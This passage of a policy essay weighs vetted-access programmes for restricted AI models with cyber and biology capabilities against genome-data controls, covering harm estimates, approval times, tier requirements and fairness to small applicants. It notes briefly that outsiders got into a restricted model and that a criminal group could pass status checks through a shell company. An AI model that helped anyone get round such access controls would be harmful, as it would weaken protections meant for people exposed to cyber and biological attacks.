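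The possible harm is much greater than with genome data. A leak from UK Biobank could expose 500,000 volunteers. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners that joined Glasswing in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people, or 200 times as many. Some would lose electricity or hospital treatment, which is worse than losing privacy. For the average loss to stay the same, a breach would have to be 200 times less likely. A deliberately released pathogen could do even more damage. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next tier of chemical and biological risk in the company's policy, so the worst cases may not yet be within reach of any user.

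On the other hand, breaching a genome agreement is often harmful in itself, because nobody can take back a copied record. Someone who gets into a restricted model still has to choose a target, carry out an attack and avoid getting caught. The group that gained access in April reportedly never attempted an attack. Most breaches of vetted access may therefore cause no harm, while a few could do enormous damage, so a provider learns little from a first year without incident.

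The two kinds of secret also need guarding for different lengths of time. A volunteer's genome identifies them for life and reveals something about their children. A cyber capability needs guarding only until defenders have repaired the flaws it can find or anyone can get the same help elsewhere. If Anthropic's forecast of 2 June is right, many other developers will have models like Mythos Preview by the middle of 2027. Vetted access for cybersecurity is therefore better thought of as a way to give defenders time, and a programme that leaks a little may still succeed if most of them fix the flaws in their systems before attackers can use them. For biology, where repairs are much slower, the restrictions would have to hold for years, and data controls make more sense.

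### Too strict or too loose

Some of the people these programmes are meant for have found them easy to use. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) had a request blocked in the morning, applied to Anthropic's programme and was approved by the afternoon, whereas UK Biobank's applicants wait 15 weeks on average. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access suggests that such quick approval is not unusual, although somebody with a public record of security work is easy to approve.

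The higher tiers are harder to get into. A freelance tester can't apply for Red Team Access, and a small firm without professional accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic said reviews for this tier were taking longer than two weeks because of demand. Firms that want to sell a product in which customers give the model their own instructions can't yet get approval.

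Biologists have had more reason to complain. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use its weaker Opus models for now. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but offers relief only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A small university in Kenya is unlikely to be one of them. NTI asks for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied, partly to avoid this result. OpenAI and Anthropic publish criteria, but both can withdraw access at their own discretion. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after only seven days, but it describes no independent appeal. GISAID's users had a similar complaint.

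Others think the programmes protect too little. Fortune reported that David Lindner, a security chief, was not surprised that outsiders got into Mythos so quickly. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval from Anthropic within a few days, on the understanding that some things, such as writing ransomware, stayed off limits. Helton thought these limits were "more of a suggestion" than a hard control. This is one practitioner's impression of an early version of the programme, and Anthropic has since added tiers and stricter security conditions. But OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that it does not expect its measures to prevent all potential misuse, and that they also rely on its other safeguards.

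Both complaints can be right, because they concern different people. Checks of status, such as registrations and service agreements, shut out the freelance tester and the Kenyan biologist, yet a well-organised criminal group could pass them by setting up a shell company and waiting a year. Checks on behaviour would be fairer to the tester and the biologist. A developer could admit an unknown applicant to a low tier with full logging, and raise the tier after some months of ordinary work. It could refuse the top tiers to anyone who wants an exemption from logging, however famous the company. Large customers would dislike this rule, because they are the most likely to ask for an exemption.

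OpenAI and Anthropic could help settle the argument by publishing how many applicants they refuse, how many users they remove, and how many of those removals began with their own monitoring and how many with a tip. No such figures have turned up for any of these programmes. NIH did publish a list of violations, although its records have gaps.
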